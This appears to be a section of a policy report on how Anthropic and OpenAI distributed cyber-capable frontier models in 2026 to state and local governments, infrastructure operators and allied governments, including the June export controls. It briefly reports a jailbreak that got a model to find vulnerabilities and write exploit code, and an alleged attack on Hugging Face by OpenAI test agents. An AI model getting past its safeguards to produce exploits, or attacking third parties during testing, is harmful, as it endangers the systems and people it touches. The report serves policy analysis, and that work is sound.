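The CIS playbooks are sound preparation for buying an AI service, but they are less help to a team facing a long list of flaws that a model has just found, because they concentrate on responsible adoption. CIS published them on 19 March, 19 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A governance board is also a lot to ask of an office with one IT employee, though a small town could adapt the sample policies rather than write its own from scratch.

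### Anthropic's cohort of June 2026

Anthropic made the year's first large offer specifically for state and local security teams. It committed up to $15 million in credits for its Claude models, and smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. Larger bodies, such as districts that run power, water, transit or ports, might get additional places in the program. Anthropic's staff would provide weekly training and technical support, and participants would work with technology leaders from other governments.

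GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic would cap the cohort at 100 members. The headline is misleading, because members got credits and help but no special access to Mythos. StateScoop reported that the credits were for publicly available products, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code and Claude Security, and that Anthropic described the programme as distinct from Project Glasswing.

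One hundred places would cover about one in 900 local governments. Anthropic planned to admit further cohorts over the summer, but $15 million pays for only 150 awards of the full amount. That sum is a twentieth of what the associations wanted from the Senate for a single year. Unlike a grant, Claude credits can't pay for staff or new equipment.

### What $100,000 in credits buys

A rough calculation suggests that the credit itself would go a long way. The estimate below uses two of Anthropic's published Mythos prices, because they give a cautious upper range: the cohort used Opus 4.8, a less powerful model that probably costs less. It rests on four assumptions:

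- The model reads ten tokens for every one it writes.
- A line of code averages ten tokens.
- The model goes over each line 50 times while it tests possible flaws.
- The government gets no further discounts and pays no other fees.

| | Mythos 5.2 price | Mythos Preview price |
|---|---|---|
| Per million tokens read | $8 | $25 |
| Per million tokens written | $40 | $125 |
| Tokens read for $100,000 | 8.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
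| Cost to search a million lines of code | $6,000 | $18,750 |
| Code searched for $100,000 | About 17 million lines | About 5 million lines |

The figure of 50 readings is a guess. At 500 readings, the credit would cover a tenth as many lines, or 1.7 million at the Mythos 5.2 price. That would still be enough for many small governments, which write little software of their own.

Staff time limits how many of the vulnerabilities found with AI an office can fix. Anthropic told StateScoop that one state's security team had used its products to find more than 40 vulnerabilities within hours. If each takes four hours to confirm, repair and test, 40 of them would occupy one person full-time for four weeks. An office whose only technician can spare half a day a week would need about 40 weeks.

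### OpenAI's offer and the MS-ISAC pilot

In September OpenAI extended the terms of its GSA agreement (free licences and half-price usage until the end of 2028) to all state, local and tribal governments, with no limit on places. OpenAI says the offer covers a public workforce of about 23 million people, including those in federal agencies. GSA's release describes an agreement for federal agencies, so the state and local terms seem to depend on OpenAI's promise.

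The offer also opened OpenAI's vetted cyber programme to every level of government, making Daybreak Blue and Red available on the same terms as for federal agencies. A state with a dedicated testing team might well request Red. Blue, or even an ordinary licence, would probably be enough for a town whose main problem is installing other companies' patches.

OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC will train a group of water utilities and other public bodies to use its technology over six months, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Center for Internet Security (2026) announced the pilot on 3 September, as OpenAI launched its $1 billion Daybreak programme for front-line defenders. CIS wants participants that vary in size, region and level of skill. They will use the technology to find and confirm weaknesses, decide which matter most and support repairs, following CIS's list of basic security controls.

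If the pilot began in September, it should end around March 2027. CIS has not announced the number of places or what will happen to participants' access afterwards. It plans to publish guidance and lessons from the pilot, which could reach far more governments than the pilot itself. To be useful, that guidance would need to report how many findings were real, how long repairs took and how often the smallest teams dropped out.

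Anthropic has since offered something closer to OpenAI's vetted access. State security offices could apply to its Cyber Verification Program from October, and on 30 November the company made Mythos 5.2 available in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for US government work. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) invites account owners and administrators to apply on behalf of their security teams. This suits a state that already keeps sensitive systems in GovCloud, but a small town is less likely to have an account there, or someone with time to meet Anthropic's requirements on sign-ins and access keys.

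### Office licences and the California agreements

Most public employees who get a frontier model will use it for office work, with the standard safeguards. OpenAI's examples from the states are both office work. The company says that Georgia's revenue department cut the time needed to digitise a tax form from up to two weeks to 15 minutes, and that North Carolina's treasury identified millions of dollars in property that might belong to residents. The examples don't show how often the model was wrong, and neither use improved network security.

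California has negotiated access to AI for office use with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026) announced a half-price deal for Claude on 29 June, with free training for the workforce. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) gave details for state departments on 8 July. Claude became the first AI platform in the state's shared IT services portal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*).

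On 4 December OpenAI announced its own statewide agreement with California. State and local agencies get ChatGPT Enterprise with no monthly fee per user, half-price usage and no minimum number of users or amount of spending. OpenAI had offered every state the same discounts in September, but the agreement gives California agencies a ready-made statewide contract under which each can request a quote. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants* suggests using ChatGPT to review complex documents and manage budgets.

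For a county with 2,000 users, the waived fee is worth $360,000 a year. But the agreement does little for the county's security team, which would have to rely on OpenAI's September offer for Daybreak Blue.

The state signed despite a legal fight with the company. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that its test agents caused the July attack on Hugging Face and that it misled the public about its testing. Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, which helps explain how the state could both sue the company and sign with it. The Pentagon, by contrast, responded to its dispute with Anthropic by ordering the company's products removed from its systems.

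The main offers differ as follows:

| Offer in 2026 | Use | Places | Price | Who is eligible | Support | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cohort, June | Cyber defence with public models | Up to 100 | Up to $100,000 in free credits | State, local, tribal and territorial governments | Weekly training and technical help | StateScoop, GovTech |
| Anthropic's California deal, June | Office work | No limit announced | Half price | State agencies | Free workforce training | Office of Governor Gavin Newsom |
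| MS-ISAC pilot, September | Cyber defence | Not announced | Not announced | Selected public bodies and water utilities | Six months of training and help | Center for Internet Security, Cybersecurity Dive |
| Daybreak Blue, September | Cyber defence with fewer refusals | No limit announced | Half price | Every verified government body | Training | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, September | Office work | No limit announced | No licence fee, half-price usage | State, local and tribal governments | Onboarding, webinars and a training academy | OpenAI |
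| OpenAI's California deal, December | Office work | No minimum | No licence fee, half-price usage | State and local agencies | Statewide purchasing agreement | Constantin, OpenAI |

### Early results

There is little public evidence that these offers have made any state or local government safer. California and Texas joined Anthropic's cohort. The state that found more than 40 flaws is unnamed, and Anthropic's figure doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many the state repaired. TJ White, the head of Texas Cyber Command, welcomed the partnership but said there "remains a lot of uncertainty" about mature AI capabilities and their effects on cybersecurity. The MS-ISAC pilot has no published findings yet.

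The best example of a small team doing a large job comes from Booz Allen, a contractor, where one analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems, spread over 138 collections of code, in 12 days. Booz Allen says a review on this scale would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. A state with its own programmers might see a similar gain, but a county with only one technician would have trouble repeating it, because the county lacks the source code for most of the software it buys and the technician has other work.

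Some of what local governments most need doesn't require a frontier model. In November a Microsoft outage cut many of them off from email, and some from shared files and Teams. The cause was a fault in IT administration, not an attack, but criminals exploited that week's outages by setting up misspelled web addresses that delivered malware. Rose advised governments to prepare a backup way to communicate and to adopt a fairly small set of basic security controls.

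## Access for critical infrastructure operators

A large bank or power company can run a restricted model on its own code because it employs programmers who know the code and security staff who can check the model's findings. A rural hospital or small water utility seldom has such staff, and other companies wrote most of its software. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore deal directly with large operators and with the suppliers that many operators share. They expect to reach most small operators through intermediaries such as security firms.

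### Serving the most people first

Like OpenAI in its April plan, Anthropic gave priority to organisations whose work protects the most people downstream.

When a software maker fixes a flaw, the fix can protect every customer, as with the software that counties buy. If 500 hospitals use the same patient-record system, giving each a model would mean 500 searches for the same flaws, mostly by people who can't see or change the source code.

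A rural hospital can therefore benefit without applying for access. But it will also have weaknesses that no supplier can fix, such as a shared password or a login page left open to the internet.

Attackers used this kind of local weakness against American water systems in July 2026. CISA saw malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems that month, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. The attackers usually got in through a cellular modem connected directly to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps and valves. Even a PLC with flawless code is vulnerable if anyone on the internet can reach it and guess its password.

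A count of the people affected also doesn't measure how badly each would suffer. A billing failure at a national phone company affects far more people than the closure of a county's only emergency room, but the closure is more likely to kill someone.

### Project Glasswing's expansion in June 2026

On 2 June, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 already in Project Glasswing. The new organisations came from more than 15 countries and worked in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, industries largely absent from the first group. Many, including some nonprofits, supply code that other organisations and governments rely on.

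Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people, but did not explain how it reached that number. No American power or water utility serves anywhere near that many people, so a partner in those industries that meets the figure is more likely to make equipment or software used by many utilities than to run a local plant.

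The announcement did not list the security requirements that newcomers had to meet. They may have resembled the controls that Anthropic published in October for its top tier, such as background checks and single sign-on.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic also declined to name the new members. A hospital therefore has to ask the company behind its record system whether the company has searched the code with Mythos Preview.

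Anthropic expanded the programme because it expected many other AI companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. It also wanted to shift its support from finding flaws towards getting fixes written and installed, which had become the slower part of the work. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools eventually, while Glasswing had about 200 members.

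OpenAI had opened a direct route of its own in May, when OpenAI offered a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure.

### Why banks were early

Large banks heard about Mythos Preview before most other operators. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to Treasury headquarters. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

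The briefing was for the heads of five systemically important banks, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. These banks are so large that the failure of one could damage the whole financial system. According to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television.

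The warning to banks did not come with access to the model. JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's named launch partners, although others may have been among the 40 or so organisations that Anthropic did not name. Later that month OpenAI made finance its first priority sector, saying that sophisticated attackers favour it as a target and that global stability depends on it.

Most banks are far smaller than JPMorganChase. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) supervises 961 banks, of which 695 have less than $1 billion in assets and only 54 have more than $10 billion. Small banks commonly rent their main software from outside companies, so they depend on those companies' security, much as small hospitals do.

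The OCC can examine certain services that outside companies provide to banks, often jointly with the Federal Reserve, so examiners can inspect a supplier whose failure would hurt hundreds of small banks at once. No federal body examines the contractors of small water utilities in this way.

Regulators were slower to set rules for banks' own use of frontier models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that on 17 April the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a model that is wrong. The new guidance is aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and expressly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A bank can still scan its code with Mythos, but the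 guidance gives it no standard for checking the results.

By May the three regulators planned to ask for information about how banks manage the risks of AI models, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) took this as a sign that formal guidance would follow. The OCC also said it wanted all its banks, "rather than only a few", to have opportunities to innovate (Law360, *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*). The OCC can loosen its own rules to help small banks, but it can't make Anthropic or OpenAI give those banks access to their models.

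### OpenAI's billion dollars for smaller operators

In September OpenAI moved away from counting downstream users. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised to start "where the gap is greatest", with defenders who carry heavy responsibilities but lack the resources of the largest companies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced the programme on 3 September to 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). It has three overlapping parts:

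| Part | What it provides | Intended users |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion commitment | Subsidised Daybreak access, training, technical support and partnerships | Defenders with few resources, starting in the United States |
| Daybreak for America | A single programme for OpenAI's domestic work, including the MS-ISAC pilot | Water systems, power companies, local governments and banks |
| Daybreak Defense Network | More than 35 partner products and services that use OpenAI's cyber models | Organisations that buy security from those partners |

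The $1 billion consists of model access and human help, not a cash grant. OpenAI hasn't published how much goes to each, or whether it values the access at full commercial prices. If it uses full prices, the programme probably costs the company considerably less than $1 billion.

OpenAI wants participants to use up the commitment within six months, by about early March 2027, which means using roughly $5.5 million a day. An equal split among the 2,000 organisations and workspaces that already had Daybreak access in September would give each $500,000. A small utility with little code of its own would struggle to use even $50,000 on scanning.

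The programme gives priority to these groups:

- water and wastewater systems
- electric grid operators
- state and local governments
- community and regional banks
- nonprofits and open-source maintainers
- other organisations with limited security resources

OpenAI does not list hospitals separately, but it mentions health systems elsewhere in the announcement, and a nonprofit hospital should qualify in any case. The company has published no limit on an applicant's size or income. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* asks what an organisation protects and how the credits would help. It also warns that filling in the form does not guarantee eligibility, funding or access to a model.

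A utility that comes to rely on subsidised tools may have trouble paying for them later. Mak (2026) explained in *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense* that regulators can limit how much of their technology spending power companies recover through higher rates. OpenAI had been meeting power companies since 20 July, and in September Altman discussed Daybreak with executives from firms including Duke Energy and Exelon. OpenAI was offering to sell utilities protection against cyberattacks while revelations continued about the role of its own products in a large one.

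Little evidence about uptake is available so far. By early December, OpenAI does not appear to have announced how much of the $1 billion operators had used or how many water utilities and hospitals it had approved. The figure of 2,000 organisations dates from the launch and includes security companies, defence bodies and law enforcement. OpenAI's second meeting for utilities drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia, who together provide essential services to more than half the US population. This shows interest, mostly from larger companies judging by the number of people they serve, but attendees may not go on to use the model.

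The most concrete account of help to small operators predates the launch. After attacks on water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical assistance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that the September commitment is a thousand times larger. According to OpenAI, teams used the earlier aid to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm that they worked, without interrupting water service. OpenAI did not name any of the utilities or say how many repairs were made.

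### What an intermediary does for a small utility

OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (10 August 2026) describes how approved partners can use its models for their own customers. The partners include consultancies such as Accenture and PwC and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Sophos. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lets a partner either build the model into a product that returns a limited set of results or have its trained staff operate the model and give the customer the outcome. A water utility with no security staff would usually need someone else to operate the service.

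The example below involves a hypothetical utility with one technician, a billing system and a remote connection to its pumps. The steps follow OpenAI's published rules on who holds the account, agrees the limits and reviews the findings. The other details are inferred from how security firms normally work.

1. **Account.** The security firm applies to OpenAI and holds the account. It might use Daybreak Blue to review settings and Red to test the network by attacking it. The utility never gets direct access to the model.
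2. **Scope.** The firm and the utility agree on what the firm may test. They might include the billing server and the remote login page but exclude the live pump controllers.
3. **Data.** The utility hands over settings, activity logs and a map of its network. The firm's staff see all of it, and whatever they submit to the model also passes through computers run by OpenAI or a cloud provider. The contract should specify who may keep this material and for how long, because it would be very useful to an intruder.
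4. **Checking.** The model produces a list of possible weaknesses. An analyst at the firm tries to confirm each one and discards the false alarms. The utility's technician supplies local knowledge, for example that an apparently idle computer controls the chlorine dose.
5. **Repair.** The technician or the utility's usual IT contractor changes the settings. If the flaw is in a product the utility bought, its maker has to write the patch, and the utility may have to wait. The firm then tests the system again.

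OpenAI's description of the partner programme does not specify who pays if a test stops a pump or the security firm leaks the network map. That depends mainly on the firm's contract with the utility. Security firms often cap their liability, and a small utility has little power to negotiate a higher cap. The utility must still supply safe water and answer to its regulator, whatever the contract provides. A hospital needs a further agreement if the contractor will handle patient records, because federal privacy law gives such contractors their own duties.

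Cost is also unclear. The credit application mentions that applicants might receive partner services, but OpenAI hasn't published how much of a security firm's bill the credits would cover. For a small job, the analyst's time could easily cost more than using the model.

The network's partner products suit some operators better than others. Sophos uses OpenAI's models to check whether an attacker could follow a suspected route into a customer's network, and its analysts review the proposed fix. Cloudflare combines the models' analysis with live web traffic data to find the most urgent flaws and suggest patches. Both could help protect a utility's office systems, but OpenAI doesn't mention industrial control equipment in any of the 16 partner uses it highlights. At least five of them mainly address risks from customers' own AI tools and agents, which are unlikely to be the most pressing problem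 at a small water plant.

Another drawback of relying on an intermediary is that if an AI company suspends a security firm's account, all the firm's clients lose the service at once, just as every Glasswing partner lost Mythos 5 in June.

### Why industrial equipment is harder to test and repair

Operational technology (OT) means the computers that control physical equipment. A security team can test an office program by attacking a copy on a spare machine, but a realistic copy of a water plant needs the same model of controller and something that behaves like the pumps and valves attached to it. Testing the live plant is risky, because even a routine network scan can make an old controller stop responding.

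Obscurity used to give these systems some protection. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, Alspach (2026) reported experts' view that OT was too specialised to interest many makers of security tools, but that the expertise it required also discouraged many hackers. Mythos Preview's results on AISI's Cooling Tower range suggest that a capable model can supply some of that expertise to both attackers and defenders.

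In August, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and two other federal agencies warned of an active campaign against Siemens S7 controllers in the United States. The attackers were scouting these devices with AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, according to WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026). But basic attacks on controllers do not require a frontier model. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) first appeared on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

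Repairs are difficult too. A plant may have to stop a process to install an update, and then has to check that the equipment still behaves safely. Some controllers stay in service for decades, long after their makers stop issuing patches. POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), an article contributed by Siemens Energy, contrasts the 15 minutes in which AI can exploit a vulnerability with the months that utilities take to recover. Siemens Energy sells to utilities, and recovering from an attack is a bigger job than installing a patch, so the contrast exaggerates the gap between attack and repair. Still, finding flaws faster doesn't help much if a plant has to wait months before it can shut down to fix them.

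Operators have to put barriers around controllers that nobody can patch. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reported that after the July attacks, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency advised utilities to take PLCs off the open internet, set strong passwords and allow connections only from approved devices. A small utility can do all of this without a frontier model, and probably should before it spends time applying for one. A model could help by reading the settings and looking for connections that the technician has forgotten. Axios cautioned that many operators would still need more workers who know how to protect physical systems.

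The July attacks also show why operators need a way to work without their computers. CISA said none of the attacks caused significant disruption, but TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* listed effects including boil-water notices and a switch to manual operation, in which staff read gauges and work pumps and valves by hand. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The IT Nerd (2026) took that figure from a November report by an industry coalition that wants more money for poorer operators and better protection for equipment that nobody can patch.

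### Federal guidance on using AI in industrial systems

In December 2025, CISA, the NSA and agencies from several allied countries published voluntary principles for using AI in operational technology. The agencies advise operators to train staff in AI's particular risks, consider whether a simpler tool would do the job, and test a system before connecting it to live equipment. They also advise operators to keep a person in charge and have a safe way to keep the plant running if the AI fails. They strongly advise against letting large language models make safety decisions.

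A water utility following this advice could let a model read a copy of a controller's settings and suggest a change. An engineer would then decide whether to make it. The principles mainly address AI that helps run a plant, so they give operators less guidance on models that search the plant's software for flaws.

Large power companies must also follow CIP-010, a binding standard that requires them to record the approved configuration of important systems and control any changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a supplier can update the model behind an AI tool, and so change how the tool behaves, without altering anything in that record. Staff may then rely on a tool that works differently from the one they tested. A utility can reduce this risk by requiring its supplier to give notice of model updates and by repeating its tests before staff use the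 new version.

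## Access for allied governments and foreign partners

Siemens, a German company, makes the S7 controllers that attackers were scouting in American plants in August. If a German engineer uses a frontier model to find a flaw in them and Siemens fixes it, American water utilities get the patch too. An unpatched flaw in an American router or operating system likewise exposes ministries in Ottawa and Tokyo. An intruder in an allied government's network may also find secrets that the United States has shared.

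Allies therefore matter to any plan for distributing these models, but their access is the least secure. An American agency or utility that loses access can turn to Congress or an American court. An allied ministry depends on an American company to grant access and on American export law to keep allowing it, and has little influence over either. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used that law to bar every foreigner from two Anthropic models three days after their release.

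### Foreign access in the spring

OpenAI approached the Five Eyes first. Axios reported that in the week of 21 April the company began briefing the alliance's members to get them "vetted and signed up" for GPT-5.4-Cyber. Government applicants went through the same vetting as companies, so members seem to have been invited early but not exempted from checks. OpenAI has not said which governments completed the process.

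All eleven outside launch partners that Anthropic named for Project Glasswing were American. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) recalls hearing foreign diplomats express frustration about this even before the June controls. Britain was better placed than most, because AISI was already testing Mythos Preview in April and, according to CPO Magazine, some British organisations had early access. In the EU, officials worried for weeks about falling behind, and banks were told at one meeting to drastically increase their cybersecurity spending.

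At the end of May, Anthropic told the European Commission that it would admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Glasswing. ENISA would be the first EU body to get Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA's admission was part of Glasswing's international expansion, which Anthropic announced on 2 June. SiliconANGLE cited a *Financial Times* report that NATO had also received access.

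Anthropic did not publish the names of the new members, so the full list of foreign recipients is unknown. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that US officials were concerned about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China. They were reportedly referring to a South Korean telecommunications company, which may have been one of the recipients. South Korea is a US treaty ally, so being based in an allied country was evidently not enough to satisfy the officials.

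### The June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

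At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The rule covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials were reacting to a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026), Reuters obtained the letter and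 reported a broader fear that Chinese and Russian military intelligence could exploit the models.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not bar. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking their location would not have been enough, since a Canadian living in Texas counted as a foreigner.

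Anthropic's other models stayed available. According to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, some early Glasswing members, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, also kept the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA was cut off. Accounts differ on whether ENISA had started using a Mythos model by then or had only been promised one.

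### The legal authority for the controls

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes Lutnick's use of the letter as unprecedented in its breadth, because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

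The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

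The department had to interpret both provisions broadly. It had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote use as an export, even though a customer in Berlin who queries a model on Anthropic's servers receives only the answers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

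Another weakness of the second ground is that a regulation about military intelligence services in a few hostile countries is a poor basis for excluding a Japanese hospital or a Canadian bank. A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls soon afterwards, so the courts may never settle the question, and a future commerce secretary could try the same approach.

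### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. It argued that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

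Anthropic then checked whether other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If these results are right, the order took Fable 5 away from allies without denying the reported capability to China.

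The results address only part of the government's concern because they cover only what one jailbreak revealed. A better jailbreak might have given users more of the hacking ability that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. But it knew of no technique that broadly defeated Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

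### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter described by Fortune (2026). An annex named the partners. The State of AI reports that Reuters counted more than 100 companies and institutions. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees, but the EU's cybersecurity agency still could not use the model.

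Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. According to DW, the decision came after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company also promised the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for testing.

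| Date in 2026 | Step | Who could use the models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: a few Glasswing partners | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Lutnick imposes the licence requirement | No customers | Anthropic |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts named partners | Mythos 5: more than 100 US organisations | The State of AI |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls | No licence needed for anyone | Cyber Security News |
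| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Fable 5: the public worldwide | Anthropic |

Foreign Glasswing partners did not all get Mythos 5 back when the licence requirement ended. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other domestic and international partners. Officials therefore kept some influence over which foreigners could use the model, without a formal order that anyone could challenge.

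### OpenAI's partnerships abroad

On 22 June, while Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber and said it had extended its partnerships with organisations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the EU. Of the seven countries, only Australia and Canada belong to the Five Eyes. Axios did not report whether the partners were government bodies or which models they received.

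Capability does not easily explain the difference in treatment, since Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on the CyberGym benchmark, slightly below GPT-5.5-Cyber. The jailbreak report and concern about a partner's links to China may explain some of it, and Axios also mentioned reports of personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration. A foreign government choosing a supplier could not have predicted any of these factors from a published rule.

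OpenAI stopped being a safe alternative four days later, when it limited GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies cleared with US officials. Foreign partners had to wait with everyone else.

### How allied governments responded

The ban came just before a G7 summit in Evian, France. The State of AI reported that before the summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the ban as a warning about relying too heavily on American technology. Kerry quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, as calling it "another wake-up call … for Europe".

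Access to Mythos was a major topic at the summit, according to Axios, and President Emmanuel Macron met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says that European leaders' meeting with Trump and the AI companies was inconclusive and did not cover the directive.

Governments are also planning alternatives. The Commission had just announced a European Technological Sovereignty Package, which supports AI tools developed in the EU and proposes a law to build up computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said it would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Kerry counts about 135 publicly funded sovereign AI projects in 46 countries, many of which must predate the ban.

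A domestic model would protect a country from a sudden order to an American company, but it would take years to build and might not match the American models. American law could also still apply to it. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the AI diffusion rule that the Biden administration published in January 2025 would have extended US export controls to the weights of advanced models trained on controlled American hardware, unless the developer made the weights public. The Trump administration dropped the rule, but a later rule could revive the idea.

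Companies can offer some reassurance themselves. In 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. Such a promise would have helped little on 12 June, because Anthropic had to comply that evening and the episode lasted only 18 days. A contractual right to keep using an older model during a dispute might be more useful to a security team, since the holders of Mythos Preview were able to keep working.

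Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) predicted that many allies would welcome the end of the controls, because such models can help defenders worldwide, but their distrust may outlast the controls. Cameron Kerry compares the episode to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, which revealed the scale of American surveillance while Kerry was acting commerce secretary. The Obama administration responded with new safeguards, but the EU's highest court later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States.

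### Testing by allied institutes

Britain gets access to the models largely through AISI. The institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, and its results on GPT-6.2 Astra appeared on 1 December. These tests give British officials an early view of what attackers may soon be able to do. But they do not find the flaws in a hospital's network, and AISI could lose access if the companies stopped cooperating.

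The EU has a stronger legal position on paper. Under Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them itself or through independent experts. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409. It also reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Britain had no such powers, but it was testing Mythos Preview months before ENISA got a Mythos model.

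### ENISA's wait and the position in late 2026

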